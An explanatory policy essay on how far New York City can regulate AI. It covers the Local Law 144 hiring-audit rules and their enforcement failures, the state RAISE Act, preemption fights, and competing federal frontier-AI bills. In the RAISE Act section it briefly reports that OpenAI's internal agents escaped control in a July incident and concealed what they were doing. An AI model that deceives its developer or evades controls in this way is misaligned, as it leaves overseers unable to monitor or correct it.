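The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law covers software that scores or sorts job candidates and employees up for promotion, if the software will "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the employer's three main duties: have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

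The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The result for each group is its impact ratio:

*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often*

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 120 of the men and 63 of the women for interviews. The selection rate is 30 percent for men and 21 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can publish it and keep using the software, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination suit under other laws.

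When software gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this can miss serious bias because it ignores how far above or below the median people score.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job. Five of the men score 90 and five score 40, while five of the women score 60 and five score 10. The median is 50. Half of the men and half of the women score above it, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Yet an employer who interviews the top five candidates will meet only men. An earlier draft of the city's rules compared average scores, which would have revealed the disparity because the men average 65 and the women 35. But averages miss other patterns, and Filippi and colleagues rejected both methods.

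The rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). In some circumstances, an employer can rely on data from other companies' use of the same software, so a hospital might publish reassuring figures that came mostly from people applying to banks.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raised similar concerns about data quality and the groups the tests leave out. They work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in more thorough audits, but they also know the practical problems well.

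### Hardly anyone complied, and hardly anyone checked

Employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to a count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

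The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover theirs. DCWP's rules cover software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people. An employer who decides that a recruiter's opinion counts as much as the software's score needs no audit. Employers have a strong incentive to decide this, and outsiders can't easily check the decision.

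State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective." According to DLA Piper, his auditors made test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but DiNapoli's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations.

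The fines look adequate, but they may not deter employers if few are caught. They start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for each violation and each day, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). An employer who used unaudited software every day for a year could owe more than $500,000. But if only one such employer in a hundred were caught, the expected cost would be around $5,000 a year, which may well be less than the cost of an audit.

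DiNapoli published his findings in December 2025, a few weeks before Mamdani took office, so the failures happened under the previous administration. DCWP agreed to most of his recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking employers to demonstrate their software. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner and a bigger budget. Still, the same department would enforce the chatbot rule and the surveillance pricing ban, and violations of that ban are at least as hard to detect from outside as a biased hiring score.

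Local Law 144 also complicates Mamdani's claim that existing laws can hold AI companies accountable. The law was written specifically for AI and carried real fines, but for two years the city did very little to enforce it.

### What Albany allows

New York's constitution lets cities pass laws about their own affairs and the health, safety and well-being of their residents, provided those laws don't conflict with general state law. Under a rule called preemption, a higher level of government's law overrides a lower level's. A city law can be preempted without contradicting a state law if the legislature meant its own law to settle the whole subject. In 1962, New York City set a minimum wage higher than the state's, and the courts struck it down. Even the mayor's control of the schools depends on the legislature, which granted it in 2002 and has had to renew it repeatedly.

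New York State has its own law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it, according to *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026). Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who worked in software before entering politics, was still warning about AI's risks in October 2026, on a WNYC radio program titled *Agita over the AI apocalypse*.

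Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

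The text published by the New York State Senate applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 100 trillion trillion. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of them must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
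- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

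The act does address the fear of losing control, but mostly by making companies describe the risk. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban. It also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company that barely passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

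OpenAI might not have had to report its July accident under this act. Most of the act's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the accident caused none of these. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's agents did conceal what they were doing, and the exception may not apply because the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition.

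Another gap is that the act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. It might therefore not cover a model that stayed inside a laboratory in San Francisco. The July escape involved an internal model.

The public will also learn less than the companies tell the state. Incident reports and assessments of internal risk are exempt from New York's public records law, and the new office doesn't have to publish its first anonymous summary of incidents until 2028.

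### Could the city pass a stricter law?

Council Speaker Julie Menin's main AI bill would require outside validation of any AI system that a business sells or deploys in the city. New York State's RAISE Act doesn't obviously prevent this, since its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. San Francisco, home to several of the leading AI companies, has less freedom to regulate them because California's similar law expressly forbids cities to pass new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

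A company could still argue that one city can't burden a national market. Courts sometimes strike down local laws on that ground, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs affected. New York City could cite that case to defend a safety rule for AI sold in the city. The city's argument would be much weaker if it tried to regulate AI training in California directly.

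Even if the city won in court, a company could respond by not offering a new model in New York. That would be expensive, because the city has many well-paid office workers and about 2.5 percent of the country's population. But the model would still exist, and a dangerous one could still reach New York's computers over the internet.

### The fight over preemption in Washington

Congress can override state and city laws, and the AI industry's allies have repeatedly asked it to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Five months later, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order can't cancel a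 state law by itself. The agencies have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress.

The case for preemption is better than its association with lobbyists suggests, because a company can't easily train one model to fifty different standards. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported a federal bill in July because it would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. But by October only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports, and New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's. Complying with three similar laws isn't much of a burden for large AI companies.

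The stronger objection to preemption is that Congress might remove the state laws and put little in their place. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

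The draft targeted laws like the RAISE Act. It would probably not have affected Local Law 144 or the school ban, because they regulate how employers and schools use AI, not how companies build it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but also override state AI laws. Three days after that report, Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

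By December, the leading proposals had changed considerably. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable when their models did unintended things to other people. The government could also limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities.
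- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. She and Maloy mentioned states but not cities, though that probably doesn't matter much. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that a federal pesticide law that left room for state rules also left room for a small Wisconsin town's rules, although the law didn't mention towns. Congress can still exclude cities, so New York's lawyers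 will want to read the bill's final wording.

None of these proposals was likely to become law in 2026. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would let the government halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in early December, those measures would have begun in June 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to outperform the best human ones.

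### Which government for which fear?

Mass unemployment, concentrated wealth and power, and loss of control over AI each call for different government powers.

| Fear | New York City | New York State | National governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Minimum pay for app workers, hiring rules, its own jobs | Unemployment insurance, most tax and labor law | Large-scale borrowing, income support, national taxes |
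| Concentrated wealth and power | Purchasing, pricing rules, limits on police use of AI | State taxes, antitrust suits | National antitrust law, taxes on capital, military and intelligence policy |
| Loss of control | Its own systems, hearings | Safety plans, incident reports | Testing, licensing, limits on training, treaties |

If banks and law firms replaced much of their staff with AI, New York City would collect less income tax just as more people needed help with rent. The city has to balance its budget, so it might have to cut services or lay off its own workers. The federal government can borrow during mass unemployment, as it did in 2020. Better information would help every level of government prepare, and the draft Great American AI Act included a requirement for companies to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI.

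The city can do more about concentrated power than about concentrated wealth. It can't break up a company, and it needs Albany's permission for a new tax on the rich. But it can decide how its police use facial recognition, which matters because a government that can watch everyone cheaply is one form of concentrated power. Menin's ban on surveillance pricing also limits how retailers can use what they know about people. A mayor can't affect the repression by autocratic states that Amodei fears.

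Loss of control is the fear a city is least able to address. The Council has shown that it can put company staff under oath, and testimony can help other governments write better rules. But stopping a training run takes authority over the company or its computers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed in the House, would have a federal center track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would help officials judge when to act, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

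Limiting AI in several countries at once would require an international agreement, and the US Constitution forbids states, let alone cities, to make treaties. National governments have made little use of their power to make such agreements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift in international AI meetings away from safety and toward investment and adoption.

### Was Mamdani too vague?

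When Mamdani called the AI news "incredibly alarming" on September 14, Edwards noted that he wasn't very specific about how the city could act. That was a fair criticism of his remarks that day, but less fair to his record. He had announced the ban on generative AI for younger pupils less than two weeks earlier, and the proposed chatbot rule, with exact fines and a list of alternatives, came five weeks later.

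Mamdani has been specific about schools and customer service, where the city has power, and vague about frontier AI. The city has very little power over frontier AI, so a detailed city plan to prevent human extinction would have been less honest than no plan. He also correctly identifies the government with the most power to act when he complains about the "abdication of federal law."

But a mayor alarmed about something he can't control can still tell people who does control it and what to ask for. Mamdani did this with data centers when he backed the broader moratorium bill on the governor's desk. He could do the same with frontier AI by asking Albany to restore the RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, or by telling New York's members of Congress which of the three federal bills he prefers.

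Mamdani could also be more specific about the city's own unfinished work. The city could open the overdue office that is supposed to check its algorithms, and recheck the 32 employers in DiNapoli's audit, without new powers from Albany or Washington.
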